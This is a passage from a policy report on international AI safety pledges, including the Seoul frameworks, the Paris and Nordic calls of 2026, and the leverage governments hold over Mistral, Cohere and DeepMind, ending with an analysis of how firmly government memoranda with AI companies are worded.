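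Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to explain how it would assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. For example, a threshold might be the point at which a model gives someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. A company could still release such a model if filters and access controls brought the risk back below the threshold. If no safeguard could do that, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

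This is a duty to halt, the most demanding safety term a government could ask for, but each company chose its own thresholds. The companies also agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, which for most of the leading signatories meant the US government. OpenAI could therefore have kept this promise by briefing American officials and telling the South Korean and British hosts only what it published.

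At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU also promised to work on shared risk thresholds before the next one, in Paris, but the Paris summit ended without any.

### Did the companies comply?

By March 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google published its framework four days before the Seoul pledge, so the summit can account for at most the other nine. Meta, Amazon and xAI all published in the week or so before the Paris summit closed. This timing is the best evidence that the deadline led companies to publish frameworks they would otherwise have published later or not at all. However, xAI published only a draft, and it took about six months to produce the final version it had promised within three.

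The frameworks that companies published have large gaps. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its own oversight. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice from every other framework would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from not using methods that competitors already used. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or named the capabilities that would make it pause development.

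The criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so they are a severe standard for documents that were mostly less than two years old. The study also graded only the text of the companies' frameworks, not how closely companies followed them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses public evidence to score sixteen companies on eight promises made to the American government in 2023. Many of these promises resemble the Seoul commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so outsiders can't tell from a zero whether a company kept its promise.

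### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. It published a short model card summarising the model's abilities and risks 22 days later, and a fuller account at the end of April. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promise it made at the Seoul summit to be open about how it assesses risks and which outsiders take part.

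Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model. It had earlier described the March version as experimental. Both sides could find support in the Seoul commitments, because the signatories had promised "public transparency" without agreeing when a company must publish or whether an experimental release counts. No government ruled on the complaint, and the commitments didn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

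Google published its safety findings for Gemini 3 Pro at about the same time as it launched the model in November 2025. The criticism may have contributed, but Google had also signed the EU's Code of Practice in the meantime, which requires a risk report by the time of release.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic's original safety policy contained the clearest version of the promise to halt, saying that the company would pause training or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

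The Seoul text makes no exception for competition. A company that finds a risk intolerable and cannot reduce it must stop even if its rivals continue. Anthropic could argue that it still complies, because each signatory sets its own thresholds and could define an intolerable risk as one that its model adds to the risks other models already create. On that reading, the least careful developer would decide how much risk the others could accept.

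A serious argument for the exception is that if one cautious company pauses and its rivals carry on, the world still gets the dangerous capability, from a less careful company. A joint pledge is supposed to solve this problem, since a company gives up less by stopping if its competitors have promised to stop too. But that works only if the companies believe each other, and the Seoul hosts set up no inspections to give them a reason to, so each company had to guess whether the others would keep their promises.

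Anthropic can still choose to pause, as the six-week delay it announced in November 2026 shows, but a government can no longer cite the company's own policy as requiring a pause.

### Paris and New Delhi

Developers had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to produce the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private spending on AI in France. About sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned Europeans against excessive regulation. France did not use the meeting to examine the frameworks or question the companies that had failed to produce one.

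India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and focused it on access to AI and its economic benefits. Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments there to share anonymised information about how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. The second commitment has some value for safety, because better tests in Hindi or Swahili could expose safeguards that work only in English. But neither commitment would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

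In less than two years, the hosts went from asking companies to halt development to asking them for usage statistics. Each host chose the subjects it cared about, so nobody at one summit had much interest in checking the promises developers had made at the last.

### A call from governments alone

Safety again became the main subject of these declarations in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which no company signed.

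The leaders ask companies to adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional bodies to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

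At its launch on 21 September, the appeal had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission supported it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, France, Japan, India or Britain.

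Britain's absence was odd, since it had started the summits. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called it noticeable, and pointed out that Andy Burnham had committed Britain to leading a global agreement of its own in his speech to the UN General Assembly. He may have preferred to keep his support for that project, which he wants to pursue through Britain's presidency of the G20. In November Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office.

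Stubb and Støre held an online follow-up on 28 October, and Romania took part (Calea Europeană, *Dan Neculăescu*, 2026). Leaders from 31 countries attended. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested states would next study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. The organisers had attracted more governments within five weeks, but they had still not agreed what to require.

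A company also can't fully meet the first request on its own. It can test its own models, but making testing mandatory for its competitors takes a law. Some of the signatories could pass one, and the Commission can already take a model off the EU market, but none of them promised in the appeal to act against a company that ignored it. Chatham House described the document as "just a call to action".

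### The Paris call of November 2026

Macron convened the companies again on 9 November, at a meeting of about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. Six states signed the resulting declaration: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI were among the most advanced developers of general-purpose AI.

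Official accounts of the signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out Sakana AI. The three countries may have joined overnight, since the declaration was open to new endorsements. They had also all attended the meeting, so somebody may have confused the list of attendees with the list of signatories. Press reports that evening still counted six states.

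The developers committed to disclosing what their models can do, where they fail and what risks are known. They also promised mechanisms for shutting down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This goes further than the usual promise to test a model before its release, and it addresses AISI's concern that companies run their most powerful systems internally for months. But the developers did not agree when they would use these mechanisms. The Seoul signatories had at least promised to stop at a threshold, even if they set the threshold themselves.

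The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets AISI test its models can keep this promise without changing anything, and a company that allows no outside testing could say that this is its existing practice.

Other parts apply to companies and governments together. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. If they do, a government with no testers of its own could compare one company's results with another's. They also agreed to share timely information about serious cyber incidents and cases in which an AI system escapes control. The signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that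 national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country with no such standards. Governments agreed to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that their laws should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where participants wanted immediate results, but the Canadian version of the sentence omits the word. Neither government announced a verification body. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement.

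Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. xAI is also missing from the published lists. All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments. In September they had also signed a White House accord, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, that contains voluntary safety measures and no formal means of enforcement, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). So they had no general objection to signing voluntary promises. They may have disliked something in the French text, or felt that a pledge in Washington was worth more to them and was enough.

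### What the pledges changed

Summits have led companies to make some concessions, but ones that required little of them. Several of the nine companies that published frameworks after Seoul would probably not have done so by February 2025 without a deadline. Critics can also cite the signed commitments when companies fall short, as they did with Google. But no developer appears to have cancelled a model because of a summit commitment, and the one that might have required it has become weaker since 2024.

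The pledges had more effect once legislators took up the same ideas. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. South Korea's AI law requires risk assessment for the largest models. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code must have a framework and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This resembles the Seoul promise to halt, but the AI Office can now ask to see the companies' reasoning. Britain, which hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, has no such law.

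It is debatable how far Seoul caused this, since lawmakers could have copied Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies without any summit. But the summit probably helped, because companies that had publicly promised to write a framework could hardly call the same duty unworkable when it appeared in a bill. A host that wants its declaration to matter should therefore choose wording precise enough to become law, with a date and a named recipient for the documents. The Paris call of 2026 has neither, though the Seoul commitments did include a date.

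As with a grid connection, a government should settle its terms before the chief executive appears in public with the president, because afterwards the company has its publicity and the host has only a promise. In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents. Bengio's own organisation, LawZero, still supported the Paris call a few weeks later, which suggests that people who think a pledge inadequate may still want it in writing.

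Hosts also reduce the value of what they offer by competing with each other. Suppose a developer expects one government's public endorsement to bring it trust and goodwill worth $20 million, a second to add $5 million and a third only $1 million. If only one host were offering an endorsement, it could ask for an independent audit costing $8 million, and the developer would agree. If two other governments have already endorsed the company for free, the third host can ask for almost nothing. Between September and November 2026, developers could sign one declaration in Washington and another in Paris, and Burnham was preparing a third for the G20.

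Google and Meta seem to have faced few consequences so far for refusing to sign the Paris commitments. BetaKit questioned how effective the commitments could be without broader support, but that criticism applies as much to the declaration as to the companies. Refusing to sign is more embarrassing when almost every competitor has signed and the public can check whether the commitments are met.

Governments could agree to endorse only companies that have kept their earlier promises. Before the G20 summit in November 2027, for example, Britain could publish a table showing which developers have an up-to-date framework, report serious incidents and let outsiders test their models before release. It could then invite only those that do all three to appear with the leaders. The threat to leave a company out would be most believable if Britain were ready to hold the event without OpenAI or Google.

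## What hold do governments have over AI companies and researchers based at home?

France and Canada have more ways to influence Mistral and Cohere, which both signed the Paris call, than to influence OpenAI or Google. Each government regulates its home company, buys from it, invests in it and can object to a foreign takeover. But neither company builds the most capable models, so safety terms that bind only these two would do little to reduce the most serious risks.

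### Where Mistral and Cohere stand

Mistral unveiled its newest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. According to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, Mistral trained it for two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and admits that it trails the most advanced systems in some areas, including programming. Those figures allow a rough estimate of the computing involved. Suppose that each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and that training used 40 per cent of that capacity. Over two months, or about 5.3 million seconds, the total would be

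4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.3 million ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

Training in a less precise number format might double the figure. Either way, the model probably exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk but falls short of the 10^26 operations that Schwab and colleagues use to define the frontier. On the lower estimate, Mistral could pass 10^26 operations by running 20,000 such chips for the same two months.

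Mistral announced in September, in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, that it had raised €3 billion for more chips, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, and ASML, Nvidia and several American funds also own shares. The public investors are Bpifrance, France's state investment bank; Luxembourg; and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026) describes as the European Commission's in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in the year, more than thirty times as much. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million.

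Cohere makes smaller models for businesses and governments and has not tried to match the largest ones. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million in 2025, which Anthropic earned about every three days in the first half of 2026. Cohere (2026) says its recurring revenue grew 165 per cent in the year to September 2026 and that it now has 300 customers.

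Cohere is also taking over Aleph Alpha, a German company that had already given up competing to build large language models. The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. According to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose*, the deal was expected to close by the end of 2026. In October, Cohere began raising up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, in a round led by the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The German article *Cohere* (2026) notes that the C$7 billion is a target and that industry observers expect a stock market listing, although Cohere has not announced one.

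### What governments got for their support

France has helped Mistral since its first months. Mistral developed its first model partly on Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy, and the French armed forces later signed a framework agreement to use its products. In February 2025 Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Mistral mentioned no promises to its public investors, including on safety or jobs, when it announced its latest funding.

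Canada has been more explicit about what it wants in return. In 2024 it offered Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*, and Cohere spent it on capacity in a Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. In October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would buy up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. He did so on the first day of a Canada–EU summit (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*), and the timing also gave the company some diplomatic backing.

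*Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists what Cohere promised. By 2030 it must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there. It must also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, and invest in research partnerships. The only safety promise is to "keep working" with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with no required test, deadline or penalty. The full contract could contain more, but the government would probably have mentioned a right to test Cohere's models if it had secured one.

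Canada has not said what share of Cohere it will own. At the announced valuation, C$1.6 billion would buy 4 to 5 per cent, too little to outvote the other shareholders together. But Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the investment "gives us a seat at the table", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*.

Germany may have obtained more control through a €1 stake in Cohere, which its finance ministry approved in November and which carries extensive special rights, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026). In return, Cohere will help make Germany more competitive in AI and protect jobs, research and investment there. Germany had considerable leverage because Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha needed its approval. It had also promised to be a major customer and to favour "sovereign" AI in public purchasing, according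 to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Germany is now considering a much larger stake, and *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* reports that the money could come from a secret €4 billion item in the 2027 budget.

A special share in a company, often called a golden share, could give a government a veto over moving the head office or selling the company. It could also let the government delay a model's release until the national safety institute had tested it. EU law limits golden shares, and the Court of Justice has struck down several that discouraged foreign investors. But the court accepted Belgium's special rights over gas companies, which were narrow and protected the country's energy supply, so a right limited to serious safety risks might survive too.

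Neither Canada nor Germany seems to have asked Cohere for pre-release testing, which is understandable. A condition on Cohere alone would burden a company that already struggles to keep up with American rivals, and it would do nothing about those rivals' more capable models. But testing would be only a small burden on Cohere, and Canada could then ask OpenAI for the same thing without appearing to single out an American company. Canada will pay the C$1.6 billion in stages, so it could still make the next payment depend on Cohere letting the safety institute test each major model before release.

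### Takeovers, searches and staff

A government can also stop a foreign company from buying its leading AI company. France treats AI as a critical technology, and an investor from outside the EU needs permission to take control of a French AI company or to exceed 25 per cent of the votes in an unlisted one. Chatham House recommends this kind of review for countries that choose to specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, so that they can block foreign purchases of strategically important capabilities.

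These rules help less when a company sells many small stakes. Investors together received about 14 per cent of Mistral for the €3 billion it raised in September, so Samsung could not have crossed the 25 per cent line in that round. Foreign shareholders can gain influence gradually without giving ministers anything to veto. Nvidia owns shares in both Mistral and Cohere and supplies the chips that both need, so it could influence either without buying more shares.

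Authorities have more direct powers over a company when its staff and premises are in the country. Police can search an office, courts can order managers to hand over documents, and labour inspectors can question employees. French prosecutors searched X's Paris office in February 2026 during an investigation that included its chatbot, Grok. Foreign companies with a local office face the same powers, but Mistral would find it much harder to leave because its leadership and most important researchers are in France.

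### When the company influences the government

Mistral affected French policy within months of its founding in 2023. EU negotiators were then deciding whether the AI Act should impose binding duties on foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed such duties and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was a co-founding adviser and shareholder of Mistral, had argued publicly that the law could kill the company. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, was making a similar case in Berlin.

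France had its own reasons to worry about competitiveness, so Mistral's lobbying was probably not the only cause. The campaign also failed in its main aim. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding duties, with exemptions for some open models. Macron criticised the text in public, but France accepted it in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which included an investment that British regulators reviewed and found too small to matter. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because they had heard for months that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies.

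A government that wants a domestic champion such as Mistral to succeed has a reason to oppose any rule that would burden it, even if the same rule would restrain OpenAI and Google far more. France's position weakened the EU's threat to all foundation-model developers while the EU was deciding how strong to make it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later signed a letter from European business leaders asking for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. Lawmakers have since delayed the Act's rules for high-risk applications, though many other companies had also lobbied for a delay.

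The companies' record on safety is mixed. Cohere and Mistral both promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Cohere did so, but Mistral missed the deadline, although the summit was in its home city. Both companies signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, and the Code's safety chapter probably applies to Mistral's large new model.

Mistral also planned to spend three weeks working with cybersecurity specialists and public authorities on Mistral Large 4 before publishing its weights on 27 October, according to Boursorama. Customers could already try the model during that time, but publishing the weights cannot be reversed, so testing the model beforehand was still worthwhile. Three weeks is a short time to find and fix a serious problem, and Mistral alone decided whether to publish them.

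### How good does a substitute have to be?

Supporters of domestic champions could still argue that these companies strengthen a government in its dealings with American developers. A ministry that can switch to Mistral has less to lose by blocking OpenAI. HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake* quotes Sean Mullin of the Munk School in Toronto, who does not expect Cohere to replace the American companies but thinks Canada and Europe need options.

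In the earlier invented example, a government valued a testing agreement at $120 million a year but would lose $200 million by blocking the developer's model. If users could recover more than 40 per cent of that loss by switching to a domestic model, blocking would cost less than the agreement was worth, and the developer would have reason to worry about being blocked.

However, a national champion such as Mistral or Cohere adds little leverage in a dispute with a single American developer, because users would usually switch to another American model. It matters more when a government confronts all the American developers at once, or if Washington cuts off access to all of them. Suppose American models are worth $2 billion a year to a country's users, and testing agreements with every developer are worth $600 million. Losing the models to secure the agreements would be worthwhile only if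 the domestic substitute recovered more than 70 per cent of the loss.

How close Mistral or Cohere comes to that depends on the task. A slightly older model can summarise documents or answer routine letters almost as well as the newest one, but it may be much less useful for defending a power company's network if attackers have a better model. Mistral argues that governments shouldn't rely on a closed supplier for cyber defence, because the supplier can switch off their access. The concern is reasonable, though raising it also helps Mistral sell its own models.

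A substitute also needs enough chips to serve everyone who switches. A company with a few hundred customers could not take on a whole country's hospitals, banks and ministries in a week. Open-weight models help somewhat, because a government can run them on any suitable machines and keep them even if the developer goes bankrupt or moves abroad. But France does not need to own part of Mistral to do this, and could use a Chinese open-weight model in the same way if it trusted it. Chatham House suggests that countries that want to buy from several suppliers insist on compatible systems, so they can switch quickly. That would make an existing substitute more useful and probably cost much less than building a new one.

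*Capability club*, a February 2026 essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, acknowledges that building a frontier model may be too expensive for any of these countries alone, and argues that middle powers should share chips, data and research. Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha is a small version of this idea, but each government has asked for jobs and investment on its own territory, so the company must now satisfy two sets of national demands.

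### Where the researchers are

Middle powers train and employ many of the people whom frontier developers want to hire. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of these researchers, 47 per cent took their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. Among roughly the top 2 per cent of the field, 57 per cent worked in the United States, 12 per cent in China and 8 per cent in Britain. These figures are four years old and miss people whose employers no longer let them publish, so they are only a rough guide to who builds frontier models today.

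Foreign developers came to Toronto, Montreal, Paris and London largely because good researchers already lived there. In 2013 Google bought the start-up of Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opened laboratories in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio had built Mila, a large research institute. Meta opened a laboratory in Paris in 2015.

These laboratories have also produced founders for local companies. Two of Mistral's three founders came from Meta's Paris laboratory and the third, Mensch, from Google DeepMind. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, had worked at Google Brain. Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta, started a new company in Paris after leaving. A foreign laboratory can therefore add to a country's talent as well as draw on it, though its best people may spend years improving an American company's models.

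Governments have paid for much of AI researchers' training. Canada has promised more than C$5 billion for AI since 2017, according to *Cohere*. ECFR reports that France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025, backed by 30 leading researchers. Neither programme can oblige scientists to stay. DeepMind closed its Edmonton office in 2023, although Canadian public money had supported AI research there for years.

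A government could attach conditions to its research funding and scholarships. It might fund a professor's laboratory only if the professor spent a day a week helping the national safety institute, or require students with public scholarships to work in the country for a few years. Such conditions would strengthen the state's own testing team, but strict ones would lead some people to study elsewhere. The conditions would also put little pressure on a developer that could hire the next-best candidate.

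### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind is the most valuable AI laboratory on a middle power's territory. Its headquarters are in London, but Google owns it and makes the final decisions in California. When Google bought the start-up in 2014 for more than $500 million, people saw the deal as a vote of confidence in British AI. Chatham House now calls Britain's failure to keep the company a major strategic loss.

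British ministers almost certainly could not have stopped Google from buying DeepMind in 2014 under the law at the time, because DeepMind had little revenue and no obvious link to national security. The National Security and Investment Act now gives them the power to block such a sale, but they cannot use it to undo that one. DeepMind's founders themselves asked for a safety term, and Google agreed to create an ethics board for the technology, but the board's work was never made public. In 2025 Google dropped its published promise not to develop AI for weapons. The founders had most of their leverage before they signed, and neither they nor the British government held a share that would have let them enforce Google's promises.

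Parliament can regulate what DeepMind does in Britain. It could, for example, require anyone leading a very large training run from a British office to notify the government first. Google, which owns DeepMind, could avoid the rule by putting a team in California in charge, and much of the computing happens in its data centres abroad. Moving one project would be easy, but moving the whole laboratory would be slow and expensive because many researchers have homes and families in London and could join a competitor there instead of leaving. A modest rule would therefore be unlikely to drive DeepMind out, but a British government proud of hosting it may not want to take even a small risk of losing it.

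### Competing for offices and people

Britain has tried hard to attract other developers. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that officials were courting Anthropic after its dispute with the US Defense Department. Their proposals ranged from a bigger London office to listing its shares in London as well as New York. Anthropic announced that month that it would take a London office with room for about 800 people, roughly four times its staff there. In October it filed to list on Nasdaq. OpenAI had said in February that London would become its largest research centre outside the United States.

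Both announcements contained investment terms but no safety terms, and the companies probably wanted larger offices anyway, because London has the staff they need. An office may help AISI indirectly, since AISI's testers can easily meet the developer's engineers in person and staff can move between the two. But it also gives the developer leverage over the government, because a minister who has celebrated 800 jobs will be reluctant to pass a law that Anthropic says might endanger them.

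Visas are the tool that ministers control most directly. A researcher coming to Britain on a five-year Global Talent visa pays around £6,000 upfront, mostly for health care, and the government could waive this for people joining a company that accepts testing by AISI. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but a faster visa decision could be worth more when the company is competing for a researcher. The government could also threaten to withdraw a company's licence to sponsor foreign workers. It can do this when a company breaks immigration rules, but a court would probably object if the real reason was a refusal to hand over a model.

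Government money is even less likely to decide where the best researchers go. In 2025 Britain created a £54 million fund to bring leading scientists in all fields to the country. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million each, more than the whole fund.

Governments cannot stop people from leaving, but employers can delay them. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used noncompete agreements to keep some departing British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them. The British government has considered limiting these agreements, which would help start-ups and perhaps AISI to hire. California already refuses to enforce most of them.

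The researchers' most useful contribution to safety may be what they know. Staff in London can see how a company uses its unreleased models, which is what AISI's directors worry about most. British law protects workers who report serious dangers to certain official bodies, but AISI does not appear to be on the list. Ministers could add it without a new Act of Parliament or the agreement of Google or Anthropic. Employees would still have to decide to come forward, and a company could restrict what its London staff can see.

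## What have governments obtained in their agreements with developers?

Governments usually record a developer's promises in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that seldom binds either side in law. The exact wording matters because there is usually no penalty for breaking the agreement. A minister can at least complain if a company doesn't do something it promised it "will" do, but a company that only agreed to "explore" an idea can drop it without breaking its promise.

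### Four British memoranda and an Australian one

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed four memoranda with AI companies in 2025. The first, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), has a single clause on safety, under which Anthropic and AISI "will continue" their joint research. On everything else, from start-ups to the AI supply chain, the two sides intend to deepen their partnership by "exploring additional opportunities".

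Cohere made a clearer promise about research than about safety. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), the company "will provide" its latest models to researchers on two government fellowship programmes, but its security work "may include exploring" research with AISI. OpenAI promised least. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists data centres, public services and a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI only as things the partnership "may include".

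The firmest of the four agreements is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Google agreed to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, to exchange information on emerging risks and signs of faster AI progress, and to give British scientists priority access to its research tools. It promised only to "seek to develop" a version of its Gemini model for schools based on England's national curriculum.

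Anthropic signed a similar agreement with Australia on 1 April 2026. Under the published text (Australian Government, 2026), the company "will align" its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres. The safety terms are technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and a plan to explore research with universities.

A rough count shows how much of this wording is firm. It covers every clause (a sentence or list item) that describes what the company will or might do, alone or with the government. It leaves out introductions, opinions, aims and general legal terms. A clause is tentative if it contains "may", "might", "could", "explore", "seek", "intend" or "identify", or comes from a list introduced by one of those words. Otherwise it is firm. A clause counts as a safety term if it belongs to the part of the memorandum about AI safety, security or risk.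 Anthropic's British text has no such part, so there a clause counts if it concerns AISI.

The table gives these counts for the five published texts and adds three agreements known from announcements and press reports.

| Agreement | What the government offers | Investment and service terms | Safety terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | Joint work on public services | Possible work on services, science, start-ups and economic data (0 firm, 5 tentative) | Continued research with AISI (1 firm, 0 tentative) | Published; not binding; no figures |
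| UK–Cohere, June 2025 | Joint work with government digital teams | Models for research fellows; possible pilots in ministries and defence (3 firm, 5 tentative) | Joint work on security standards; possible research with AISI (1 firm, 2 tentative) | Published; not binding; no figures |
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | Joint work across departments; possible role in AI Growth Zones | Possible public-sector tools, data centres and research facilities (0 firm, 6 tentative) | Joint work on risks; possible information-sharing programme (1 firm, 1 tentative) | Published; not binding; no figures |
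| Canada–Cohere, August 2025 | Possible use across government | Exploring AI tools for the civil service | Separate partnership on research and safety, June 2025 | Not binding; no money committed |
| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Joint work with departments and scientists | Priority access to science tools; possible versions of Gemini for ministries and schools (5 firm, 5 tentative) | Priority access for AISI, information exchange, joint research (3 firm, 1 tentative) | Published; not binding; lasts 36 months |
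| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | Joint work with public bodies | Following data-centre expectations; possible help for start-ups and skills (1 firm, 6 tentative) | Exchanges with the AI Safety Institute; possible research (0 firm, 2 tentative) | Published; no legal effect; no figures |
| Singapore–Anthropic, October 2026 | Joint work on evaluation | New office, with no staff numbers | AI safety and model evaluation | No investment figure |
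| Chile–OpenAI, November 2026 | A route into the civil service | Possible staff training and help for start-ups | Not among the announced aims | Not binding; no investment set |

Of the 48 clauses in the five published texts, 15 are firm, and 8 of those are in the Google DeepMind memorandum. Half of the 12 safety clauses are firm, compared with a quarter of the other 36. Judging by their verbs, the companies were more willing to commit themselves on safety than on investment. But a firm clause can still be vague. OpenAI's only firm clause is a promise to work with the government to understand and reduce risks, and it would be hard to prove that the company had broken it.

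None of the 48 clauses contains a sum of money, a number of jobs or a deadline. None requires a company to report an incident, delay a launch or let AISI test a model before release.

The governments also promised little of value. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for public contracts. Australia likewise ruled out preferential treatment in purchasing, grants and regulation. Such clauses protect ministers from accusations of favouritism, but they prevent governments from using the memoranda to offer public contracts in return for demanding safety terms. A government would instead have to write those terms into purchasing rules that apply to every supplier.

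### Agreements elsewhere

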